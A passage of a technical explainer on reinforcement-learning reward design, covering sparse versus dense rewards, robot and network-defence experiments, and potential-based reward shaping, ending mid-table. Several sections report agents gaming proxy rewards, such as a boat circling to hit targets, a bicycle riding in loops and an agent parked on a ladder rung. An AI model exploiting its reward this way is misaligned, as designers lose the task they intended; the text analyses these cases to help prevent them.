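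The rule follows partly from how SAC learns, which is by storing past steps in memory and updating its networks on random batches of them. With ten hits in 20,000 steps, a batch of 256 steps has about one chance in eight of including a hit, and a memory of 100,000 steps would hold about 50 hits. A learner with a different memory or batch size might need a different threshold.

Vasan and colleagues then applied the rule to four real robots, which learned from camera images at −1 per step.

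| Robot and task | Time limit | Hits per 20,000 steps before training | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm: move a camera close to a bean bag | 3 s | 12.6 | 60,000 |
| the same | 6 s | 13.0 | 60,000 |
| the same | 30 s | 7.8 | 60,000 |
| UR5 arm: move the fingertip to a red target on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create, a wheeled robot: drive to a green note | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 |
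| Vector, a small wheeled robot: find its charger | 30 s | 11 | 160,000 |

All four robots learned their tasks, with five runs on each. The UR5 needed about 1.1 hours of movement and Vector about 4.4, not counting resets and battery charging. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than policies trained with a guiding reward, a much smaller advantage than in simulation. Because the experiments aimed for time limits that satisfied the rule, they are better evidence that ten hits are enough than that fewer would fail.

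*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) compares returning agents to the start at fixed intervals, which amounts to a time limit, with returning them at random moments. Fixed intervals could speed up learning more, but only within a narrower range. Intervals that were too short cut off attempts that would have succeeded, whereas random resets let some long attempts finish.

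Zhou and colleagues also found that the value of resetting depends on the reward. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley. They trained a DQN agent in a version where the valley was deeper on one side, so the car could easily waste time there. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, moderately frequent resets led to faster learning because the car found the goal more often. With −1 per step, resets made little difference, and the most frequent ones slightly hurt learning. In the ordinary valley, where the car finds the goal without resets, they didn't help under either reward.

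The formulas above show that the goal-directed and minimum-time rewards favour the same policies, but the goal-directed reward can be much harder to learn from. The minimum-time reward penalises every step, which lowers the estimated value of whatever the agent has just tried and makes it more likely to try something else. The goal-directed reward is 0 until the agent reaches the goal, so the agent's value estimates don't change before then.

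### Defending a computer network

An agent in a goal-reaching task starts far from success, but an agent that defends a computer network usually starts with a clean network and has to keep it clean. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared sparse and dense rewards for this kind of task. Most simulators for network defence use dense rewards that penalize both compromised machines and the defender's actions.

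Their main simulator, Yawning Titan, represents the network as a line of 2 to 50 computers, or nodes. The attacker enters at a fixed node and spreads along the line. On each step it attacks with 90% probability, and its attacks never fail. The defender can scan the network, restore a node or, in the extended version, place a decoy that blocks an attack. Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents with PPO for each combination of reward, network size and order of moves, and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

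Every agent was scored on the number of compromised nodes, whatever reward it had trained on. A reward calculated at the end of a step can miss an attack that the defender repairs within the same step, so the score is the larger of two counts, one made during the step and one at the end. If three nodes are compromised during a step and the defender restores one, the score for that step is 3. Lower scores are better. When the attacker moves first, the best possible average is 0.9, because the attacker takes a node on 90% of steps before the defender can respond. When the defender moves first and has decoys, the best possible average is 0.

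The table gives the average score with decoys available, across all network sizes and orders of moves. It also gives the number of runs, out of 25, that found an optimal policy on the 50-node network.

| Training reward per step | Average score | Optimal runs, attacker first | Optimal runs, defender first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative: +1 if no node is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 25 | 24 |
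| Sparse positive: +1 if no node is compromised | 2.69 | 25 | 23 |
| Complex dense: −1 per compromised node, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Dense: −1 per compromised node | 6.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse negative: −1 if all nodes are compromised | 10.29 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker moves first, restoring the lost node on every step maximizes both the simple dense reward and the sparse positive reward. The dense reward therefore favored the right behavior, but the agents trained on it failed to learn that behavior. Bates and colleagues tested whether using negative rewards caused the failure. On 10 nodes, they subtracted 1 from every sparse positive reward, and the agents did about as well as before when the order of moves was fixed. A dense reward of +1 for each clean node still did about as badly as −1 for each compromised one.

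Constants did matter in another test, because they gave the values the kind of offset that reward centring removes. The standard version of PPO limits value and policy updates jointly, so large value errors also restricted the policy updates. Separate networks with separate limits, and some further tuning, removed most of the effect.

With the sparse negative reward, the defender often loses the whole network early in training and can learn from the penalties. As it improves, total losses become rare and the penalties stop. Bates and colleagues attribute the poor results to this fading signal. The reward also stops distinguishing between policies long before the defender performs well. Suppose each attack takes one node and the defender restores one every second step. The attacker gains about 0.4 nodes per step and holds 40 of the 50 by the end of the episode, but the defender still receives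 the maximum total reward of 0, the same as if it had kept the network clean. Which of these tied policies the defender learns is therefore largely left to chance.

The sparse positive reward does worse than the dense reward when the defender has no decoys and moves first. The attacker then acts last in each step, so the network can end the step clean only if the attacker does nothing, which happens 10% of the time. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier and smaller version of the study, identified this case. On 50 nodes, the sparse positive agents averaged 12.68 compromised nodes and the dense agents 8.30, and the dense reward also did better on 10 and 20 nodes. Adding decoys made a clean network easier to reach, which reversed the ranking. On 50 nodes, the sparse positive agents then averaged 1.36 compromised nodes and the dense agents 8.42.

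Sparse rewards have a large advantage in this simulator, but the choice of algorithm can also reverse it. Bates and colleagues repeated the 2026 experiments with DQN, and the two best sparse rewards again led on average. But when the defender moved first, with decoys, the simple dense reward scored 0.77 (lower is better), compared with 1.25 for the sparse positive-negative reward and 2.12 for the sparse positive reward.

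Bates and colleagues add that sparse rewards work well here partly because each episode begins in or near the goal state, so the agent collects its reward from the first steps and has to learn how to keep it. A robot that starts across the room from its target doesn't get this early reward, and they don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

### Why the score must come from outside

Each agent's own reward is a poor guide to how well it defended. When the attacker moved first and decoys were available, the sparse negative agents earned an average of 0.0 per episode, the highest reward they could get, while the attacker held 9.3 nodes. The simple dense agents earned −492.9 but lost only 4.1 nodes. Choosing the agents with the higher reward would have meant choosing the worse defenders. The two rewards are in different units, but rescaling them would not fix the problem, because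 an agent can defend badly and still get the highest possible reward if that reward ignores most of what matters.

The same problem affects measures of how stable training is. Bates and colleagues report that sparse rewards fluctuated far less than dense ones from one point in training to the next (0.11 thousandths for the sparse positive reward and 2.33 for the simple dense one). But they computed the fluctuations from the training rewards themselves, and dense rewards on a 50-node network cover a much wider range, so some of the difference may be due to scale. When they measured variation between runs and adjusted for scale, both rewards had a value of 0.12.

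Even an outside measure needs to match what the designer cares about. Bates and colleagues ran a second set of experiments in MiniCAGE, a more realistic simulation with 13 machines in three parts: user machines, enterprise machines and an operational section whose server is the attacker's final target. The standard reward, which is dense, subtracts 10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server, 1 for each compromised enterprise machine, 0.1 for each compromised user machine and 1 each time the defender restores a machine. They compared agents trained on this reward with agents trained on adapted versions of the sparse rewards.

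| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines, average | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Compromised machines, worst 5% of results | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access to enterprise machines per episode | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Standard reward per step, mean | −1.37 | −1.01 | −0.99 |
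| Standard reward per step, median | −0.97 | −0.96 | −1.09 |

The sparse positive reward has the best average, but only by 0.12 machines, and its 95% confidence interval slightly overlaps that of the standard reward. Its worst results are clearly worse than the standard reward's. Its agents mostly kept the attacker among the user machines, but they let it disrupt the operational server about nine times as often. Agents trained on the standard reward protected the server but repeatedly let the attacker into the enterprise machines.

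Bates and colleagues consider the sparse policy better aligned with the aims of network security, because user machines have the fewest privileges. They suggest that more tuning might remove the bad cases. They also raise the possibility that giving up the enterprise machines is the best way to protect the server, though they think no real organisation could accept this. An operator whose server runs a power station might still prefer to give them up. Counting compromised machines cannot settle the question, because that server and an office laptop each add one to the count. A designer has to decide how serious a disruption is before looking at the scores, or report the separate measures side by side.

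### When each choice is favoured

Sparse rewards work best when the agent earns them often enough at the start and can still earn more by improving. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model that solves puzzles by generating video, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised the model's success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, the rate only went from 2.4% to 2.5%. While full solutions are still rare, partial credit for getting some of the structure right gives the model something to learn from.

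Robots and simulated agents can also struggle to learn from sparse rewards. In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025), a navigation agent received 2.5 for reaching its destination, a penalty of 0.0001 per step and a reward for each reduction in the remaining distance. When the experimenters removed the distance reward, the agent failed completely. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) reports a milder case, in which one method performed far worse than another on two robot-arm tasks under the original sparse reward. Retraining the weaker method on a distance reward made the gap 3.6 times smaller, as measured on the original tasks.

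A designer who wants to keep a sparse reward can instead make success more frequent, for example by changing the time limit or using a curriculum, a series of tasks that become gradually harder. Vasan and colleagues demonstrated a curriculum on the two robot arms, starting with a loose definition of reaching the target and tightening it over 200,000 steps. Oppliger and colleagues started some crystals within 15 degrees of alignment and widened the range each time the agent's success rate passed 90%. Adding practice tasks alongside the main one can also make success more frequent.

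Dense rewards are the better choice when early success is too rare for any of this to help, or when training time is limited and the designer is confident about which steps count as progress. The crystal experiment fits the second case, because turning towards the target was nearly always right and the sparse reward's only drawback was slower training. The drones with obstacles in their way are a counterexample.

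Designers can also train an agent on a dense reward and judge it on a sparse one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for a two-player fighting game. The standard algorithms could not learn to play well from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the training reward combined damage dealt, damage received and a bonus for winning. Win rate remained the natural measure of performance, and the dense reward was meant to be higher on average for fighters that win more often. According to the paper, changing the weights of the reward's terms makes the agent more or less aggressive.

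Whether the dense reward agrees with the win rate depends on those weights. Suppose a fighter wins six matches in ten by 10 points of damage each and loses the other four by 50 points each. Overall, it takes 140 more points of damage than it deals. If damage dealt and received count equally, and the penalty for a loss equals the bonus for a win, this fighter gets a higher total reward than its opponent only if the bonus is more than 70 points. With a smaller bonus, training would favour the opponent's style, and the mistake would be visible only in the win rate.

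## Adding guidance without changing the best policy

Most of the dense rewards in the previous section replaced a sparse one. A designer can also keep the task's own reward and add a second reward to guide the agent, which is called reward shaping. The designer still judges the agent by the task reward alone, but the agent may learn to collect the added reward instead of doing the task.

### A bonus the agent can collect repeatedly

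Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It received a reward while heading towards the goal and no penalty while heading away.

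Amodei and Clark described a well-known case from 2016 in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent was supposed to complete laps as quickly as possible, and it received a reward for hitting targets along the way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recounts that the agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without completing the lap.

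A chain of four states is enough to reproduce the problem. The agent moves left or right between states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a move to the left in state 0 leaves it there. Entering state 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. Now the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step to the right. If the agent goes straight to the goal from state 1, its return is

0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 1) = 1.85

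If it moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 for ever, it collects the bonus on every second step, and its return is

0.5/(1 − 0.9²) = 2.63

The best policy under the combined reward therefore never reaches the goal. A bonus below about 0.27 would do no harm here, because looping would then earn less than reaching the goal. But this limit falls to about 0.02 at γ = 0.99, and it is proportional to the goal's reward. To set a safe bonus by hand, a designer has to know the task's rewards, the discount and every way the agent can go back and repeat a step.

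### Shaping with a potential

A natural repair is to charge the agent for moving away about as much as it earns for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into an exact rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

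The potential can be a rough guess at how promising a state is, such as the negative of its distance from the goal. The theorem is that, under conditions discussed below, the same policies are optimal with and without the added reward, whatever potential the designer picks.

In the chain, let the potentials of states 0, 1 and 2 be 0, 0.5 and 1. State 3 ends the episode, so its potential has to be 0. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the step from 1 to 2 and −0.55 for the step back. For the last step, from 2 to 3, it is −1, which cancels the goal reward.

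| Guidance | Return from state 1, going to the goal | Return from state 1, looping | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 for each step right | 1.85 | 2.63 | −0.78 |
| potentials 0, 0.5, 1 and 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

The potentials lower both returns by 0.5, which is the potential of state 1, so the original difference of 0.9 is intact.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for episodes:

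shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between cancels. The move into a state s_t adds γ^t Φ(s_t) to the return, and the move out of it subtracts the same amount. If the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) vanishes. If the episode never ends, the term shrinks to nothing as N grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent cannot influence it because it depends only on where the agent starts. Since this holds for every sequence, it also holds on average when moves have random outcomes. For every policy π,

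V′_π(s) = V_π(s) − Φ(s) and Q′_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − Φ(s)

where the prime marks values under the shaped reward. In each state, all actions lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes from 2025, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

The theorem also explains why adding a constant c to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends but can change it in a task with episodes. If every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), then F equals c on every step. In an episode, the last state needs a potential of zero, so the last step should add c/(1 − γ) instead of c. This amount equals the discounted sum of the constants the agent would have received from that step onward if the episode had continued. In the 3×3 grid with the pit, adding −0.4 per step made the agent prefer the pit to the goal because the pit ended the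 penalties sooner. If the last step adds −4 instead of −0.4, ending early no longer reduces the total penalty, and going to the goal is again worth 0.729 more than entering the pit or wandering forever.

All potentials keep the same optimal policies, but some guide the agent better than others. Klassen notes that if Φ(s) equals the optimal value V*(s), the optimal value of every state under the shaped reward becomes zero, which would make learning easy. In the chain, the optimal values of states 0, 1 and 2 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If these are the potentials, every step to the right gives a reward of 0 and every step to the left gives a reward between −0.19 and −0.08, so the agent can recognise the best action from the next reward alone. A designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent, but an approximation can also help. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization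 are Equivalent* that suitable initial value estimates can give the agent the same help.

### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward is not potential-based, there are some transitions and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the addition is optimal for the task. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state the assumption that the transitions can be chosen freely. The converse doesn't imply that the added reward does damage in every environment, or in the designer's own.

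The reason is easiest to follow in episodes. Let F now be any added reward. If every route from a state s to the end of the episode collects the same discounted total T(s), then the first step must make up the difference between two totals:

F(s, s′) = T(s) − γT(s′)

This is the potential-based form with Φ = −T. So if F does not have that form, two routes from some state must have total bonuses that differ by some amount D. Suppose these are the only two routes in an environment, and the task reward is D/2 higher on the route with the smaller bonus. That route is better for the task, but adding F makes the other route better by D/2.

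A designer who knows more about the environment has more freedom in choosing bonuses. If the agent in the chain could only move right, the bonus of 0.5 would be harmless because there would be no loop. With moves in both directions, a bonus of 0.2 is harmless when the goal is worth 1, but not when the goal is worth less than about 0.75. *Reward Shaping* reports that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse in 2022 under weaker assumptions about the transitions, so partial knowledge of the environment does not always help.

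Many rewards that work in practice are not potential-based. The dense reward that Oppliger and colleagues used for aligning crystals gave more for progress on early steps than it took away for the same retreat later. An agent could therefore have gained a little reward by turning a crystal back and forth, but this was much less than the 100 points for reaching the target, and the agents learned to align the crystals. The bonus of 0.001 for the centre of the 3×3 grid is not potential-based either. It did not harm the task, but it left only four of the six shortest paths optimal, whereas a potential-based bonus would have kept all six.

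### Matching the discount

The shaping reward has to use the same γ that the agent uses to discount its returns. A designer who leaves γ out rewards the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), such as the number of metres a robot got closer to its goal. This adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′), an ordinary bonus for entering states with a high potential, to the correct shaping reward.

Suppose the states in the chain have potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 0. If the shaping reward is the plain difference in potential, the agent gets 1 for stepping from state 1 to state 2 and −1 for stepping back. The last step gives a shaping reward of −2 and the goal reward of 1. From state 1, looping then has a return of 0.53, which is higher than the 0.10 for going to the goal. With the correct discount in the shaping reward, going to the goal is better, with a return of −0.1 compared with −1 for looping. The adaptive agent of Hessel and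 colleagues, which changed its own discount during training, would have to recalculate its shaping rewards after each change.

Clipping can also break the form. With potentials of 0, 2, 4 and 0 and the correct discount, the shaped reward is 1.6 for the step from 1 to 2, −2.2 for the step back and −3 for the last step, including the goal reward. If the software then clips all rewards to [−1, 1], as many Atari agents do, these become 1, −1 and −1, the same as before, so the agent again prefers to loop. Multiplying the whole shaped reward by a positive constant is safe, but the designer should do any other processing before adding the shaping.

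### Where an episode ends

Grześ shows that shaping can change the best policy if the final state keeps its potential. An agent can end an episode in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. If the starting state has a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent picks the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

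Grześ points out that dropping the shaping reward on the last step only moves the problem one step back, to the states just before the end. Instead, the potential must be zero at the end of the last step, so that the agent receives a shaping reward of −Φ(s) for leaving state s. This cancels whatever the agent has gained from potentials along the way.

The same condition applies when an episode stops because time has run out. In the chain, let the potentials be 0, 1, 2 and 0, and let each episode start in state 0 and stop after at most four moves. An agent that goes straight to the goal has a shaped return of 0.81. One that moves from 0 to 1, 2, 1 and 2 ends in state 2, which has a potential of 2, so its return is 2 × 0.9⁴ = 1.31. Hovering near the goal therefore earns more than reaching it. If the programmer counts the potential as zero when time runs out, the hovering agent's return is zero.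 State 2 keeps its potential of 2 whenever the episode continues past it.

This applies only if the learner treats the time limit as the end of the task. Some programs stop an episode for convenience and still add the estimated value of the state where it stopped, as if the agent had carried on. In that case, the state should also keep its original potential, because the potential cancels against the estimated value.

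The condition also applies when several agents learn together. Other researchers had shown that potential-based shaping preserves a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Grześ looked at a two-player coordination game in which the players earn 10 if they match, lose 10 if they don't, and earn 9 if the first player takes a safe option. If the potentials at the end of a two-step game are not zero, shaping can introduce a new equilibrium.

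If γ equals 1, discounting does not shrink the leftover term, even in a long episode. Klassen therefore lists two extra requirements for this case: every policy must eventually reach a final state, and that state must have a potential of zero.

### Potentials that change over time

A designer may want to improve the potential while the agent is learning, for example by estimating it from experience. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this doesn't change the best policy. The shaping reward for a move from s at time t to s′ at time t′ is then γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t). The potentials still cancel because the same value of Φ is added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves. If the program updates Φ in between and subtracts the new value, a remainder stays in the return.

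Recent work with language models shows how easily such a remainder can arise. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model to divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. The potential is this score times a constant. The theorem is attractive here because the model's advice is unreliable: on 20 small navigation tasks, its plans covered only 54.8% of the subgoals that people had written down. Hounwanou and colleagues claim that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the optimal policies. They tested four potentials on a problem with three states, and the same policy was best each time, even when the potential's values were 10 to 20 times as large as the task's rewards.

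Their argument does not account for changes of subgoal. Their shaping reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), with the same subgoal g in both terms. When the agent finishes g and receives a new subgoal g′, the next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′) instead of Φ(s′, g). If the finished subgoal scores 1 and the new one 0, the agent keeps a bonus of γ times the constant. This bonus is an ordinary reward for completing subgoals, and the agent could collect it repeatedly if a later plan contained the same subgoal. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would remove the bonus. The three-state test could not detect this problem because its subgoal never changed.

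The other gap is at the end of the episode. With a potential of 1 in every state, the best return in their test fell from 0.9 to 0.71. It should have fallen to −0.1, but the final state kept its potential, which added 0.81. The extra return made finishing more attractive, so the best policy did not change. A final potential below about −1.7 would have made it better never to finish. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot cause that, but they can favour the wrong ending in a task with several, as in the example from Grześ.

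Rewards for novelty also change as the agent learns. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the potential-based approach to these rewards.

### Potentials over actions

Advice is often about actions, such as "turn right here", and a potential for states cannot always express it. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended the method in 2003 to potentials for pairs of states and actions:

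F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The cancellation works as before but now leaves −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions. In state 1 of the original chain, going right is worth 0.9, and going left before turning round is worth 0.729. If the designer encourages moving right with a potential of 0.5 and gives moving left a potential of 0, the shaped values are 0.4 and 0.729. An agent that skipped the correction would go left, against the designer's advice.

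*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to turn any advice into such a potential. The designer writes an ordinary bonus, for example 1 for each move to the right or down. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second value function for the negative of that bonus and uses that function's current estimates as the potential Φ_t. Once these estimates settle, the shaping reward equals the designer's bonus on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent only has to add back the initial potential Φ₀(s, a), which is zero if all estimates start at zero.

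One test of the method used a 20×20 grid with the goal in the opposite corner from the start. In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, agents that received the bonus directly got worse over time because they learned to go round in circles. Agents with the new method reached the goal and learned much faster than agents without advice. Agents with the new method also learned fastest in a pole-balancing task.

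The claim of invariance was wrong, and *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian et al., 2020) disputed it. The problem is clear even without the proof. If the shaping reward ends up equal to the designer's bonus, the agent learns from the task reward plus that bonus, the same reward that makes circling optimal.

The mistake is to sum the shaping rewards from the first decision instead of the current one. For a decision at time t, the future shaping rewards add up to −Φ_t(s, a), where Φ_t is the potential at that time, so the initial potential Φ₀ is correct only for the first decision. Adding back Φ_t restores the right ranking, but it also removes the advice, because Φ_t is the agent's estimate of the negative of the sum of all future bonuses and so cancels them. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also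 reports that correcting the method removed much of its benefit.

### The full set of harmless changes

Potential-based shaping is the only addition that is safe in every environment, but there are more ways to change a reward safely in a known one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out all of them for a given set of transitions. A new reward R′ keeps the same optimal actions as the old one if there is a function Ψ such that, for every state s and action a,

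E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the optimal actions and for no others. Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, and Ψ is the optimal value function under the new reward. In other words, the designer can choose any new values, as long as the optimal actions achieve them and all other actions fall short. It doesn't matter how far they fall short.

In the chain, the designer could replace the goal reward with 0 for each step to the right and −0.001 for each step to the left. This satisfies the condition with Ψ = 0 everywhere. But to write this reward, the designer must already know that right is the best direction. If the chain were changed so that the agent had to go left first, the reward would be wrong, whereas a potential added to the goal reward would still leave the best policy unchanged.

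A policy that is nearly optimal under this reward can also do badly on the real task. An agent that always goes left has a return of −0.01 under this reward, only 0.01 less than the best policy. On the real task, the same agent never reaches the goal and gets 0, while the best policy gets 0.81 from state 0. Potential-based shaping prevents this because it lowers the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount. A policy that is 0.05 short of the best one before shaping is still 0.05 short afterwards. Klassen and *Reward Shaping* both point out that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal.

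Skalse and colleagues also identify a change that redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 can replace a reward of 1 for both. This is only safe while the probabilities stay the same. If the first outcome became nine times as likely as the second, the average would fall to 0.2 under the new rewards but stay at 1 under the original ones.

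Fewer changes are harmless for agents that choose their actions with some randomness. One common rule makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βA), where the advantage A is the action's value minus the value of the best action. In state 1 of the chain, going left has an advantage of −0.171. With β = 1, the agent goes right with a probability of 54%. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises this to 85%, although the best policy is the same. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the advantages, so the probabilities stay the same too. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping and the redistribution between chance outcomes are the only changes that preserve such a policy. They prove the same for policies that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, the kind of objective that SAC uses.

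### Learners that stop short of the optimum

The theorem is about the returns of complete policies, but an agent that plans or learns within limits may never compare those returns. The simplest example is a planner that looks only N steps ahead, for some fixed N. Its plan stops before the task ends, so the last state in the plan usually keeps its potential, and the term γ^N Φ(s_N) stays in the sum. Grześ cites a proof by Eck and colleagues that shaping preserves the best policy for such planners as N approaches infinity.

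When a planner looks only a few steps ahead, the potential determines what it does. Suppose it starts in state 0 of the chain and looks two steps ahead, which is too few to reach the goal. With the potentials 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, it plans to reach state 2 and then finds the goal. If a designer mistakenly gives state 0 a potential of 2 and all other states a potential of 0, the planner stays around state 0 forever. Even in state 1, where the goal is within two steps, a plan to go left and stay there scores 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, compared with 0.9 for going to the goal. A planner that looks nine or more steps ahead would go to the goal despite the bad potential.

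Agents that learn from experience have a similar weakness, because a bad potential can send them to the wrong states for a long time. Large potentials also make the values of actions large compared with the differences between them. If state 1 had a potential of 1,000, going to the goal would be worth −999.1 and looping would be worth −1,000, so an agent whose estimates were off by 1% could easily confuse the two.

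### A wrong base reward

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for whatever base reward the designer starts from, even a bad one, so it cannot replace a clear statement of the task. If the base reward in the boat race is the points for hitting targets, circling is still optimal after shaping. If there is no base reward, every policy is equally good, and shaping doesn't change that.

When people design a base reward, they often reward states that are valuable only because they lead to something else. This mistake closely resembles shaping. Marklund and colleagues call it conflating reward with value, and give an example where a small amount of it leads to the worst possible policy.

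Their example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and an attempt to move on succeeds only with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, the agent reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and it can either stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state. The task objective is the average reward per step. Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. The best policy is to always move on. Each round then takes an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, so the agent earns (100 − 1)/102 ≈ 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which earns −1 per step.

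Suppose the designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward at the terminal goal, instead of −1. Staying at the instrumental goal, the worst policy for the task, is then the best policy under the proxy because it earns 5 per step, while completing the rounds earns only about 1.03.

Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation as the weight β in the mixture

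(1 − β)r + βV*

where r is the true reward and V* is the optimal value of each state, adjusted for the average reward. Any positive scaling or constant shift of this mixture counts as the same proxy. With the numbers above, the values of the three states are 0, 97.1 and 99.0 if one counts from the common state. The instrumental goal has almost the same value as the terminal goal because it is only one step away. Solving for the point where staying becomes the better choice gives a β of about 2%. At 3%, staying earns 1.94 per step under the proxy, while completing the rounds earns 1.00. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the best policy for the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough.

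The same values would have been harmless as potentials. A potential-based reward gives the agent V*(s′) − V*(s) on each step, without a discount because the objective is an average. An agent gains nothing from this reward by staying in place, and nothing in total by going around a loop. The proxy instead gives the agent a share of V*(s) on every step it spends in state s.

This also explains a result from Knox and colleagues that Marklund and colleagues cite. Using the optimal advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policies, whereas using the optimal value can be disastrous. The advantage of an action is the average of r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which is the true reward plus a shaping term that uses V* as the potential. But when Knox and colleagues trained agents on learned approximations of the advantage, the agents performed poorly in several episodic tasks.

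Conflation can come from a designer who adds rewards for intermediate steps, or from reward learning, in which a program infers the reward from people's choices. A common method shows people two short sequences of behaviour and assumes that they choose the one that contains more reward, but people are likely to consider what will happen afterwards as well. Marklund and colleagues analysed the case where people compare single moves from the same state, count the value of the next state, and provide unlimited data. The learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, which is the highest possible degree of conflation. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this reward produces the worst policy for any M above about 1.01.

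One agent's failure in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge fits this account. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained the agent on a reward inferred from human feedback. The player has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, so the agent went there and stayed.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever highly rewarded states are hard to revisit and valuable states with little reward of their own are easy to revisit, but they leave a general proof to future work. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value.

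Separating reward from value during reward learning would address the cause. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a model that assumes people judge a sequence by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. The model learns reward and value as two separate functions, so an agent could use only the reward function as its base reward. Marklund and colleagues warn that a perfect separation may be too difficult, and in an environment like their example, a small error would bring the problem back.

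## How guidance changes the course of learning

An added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can still affect what an agent learns from limited data, because it changes which actions the agent tries and which look good early on. This effect can be described exactly for Q-learning with a separate value for each state and action.

### Shaping as a starting estimate

In 2003, Wiewiora compared two Q-learning agents. The shaped agent starts with a table of values Q₀(s, a) and receives the potential-based reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every step, in addition to the task's reward. The unshaped agent receives only the task's reward, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both agents go through the same experiences, each update changes both tables by the same amount.

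For example, in the four-state chain from the previous section, the agent moves from state 1, which has a potential of 0.5, to state 2, which has a potential of 1. The task reward is 0, γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and Q₀ is zero everywhere.

| | Shaped agent | Unshaped agent starting at Φ |
|---|---|---|
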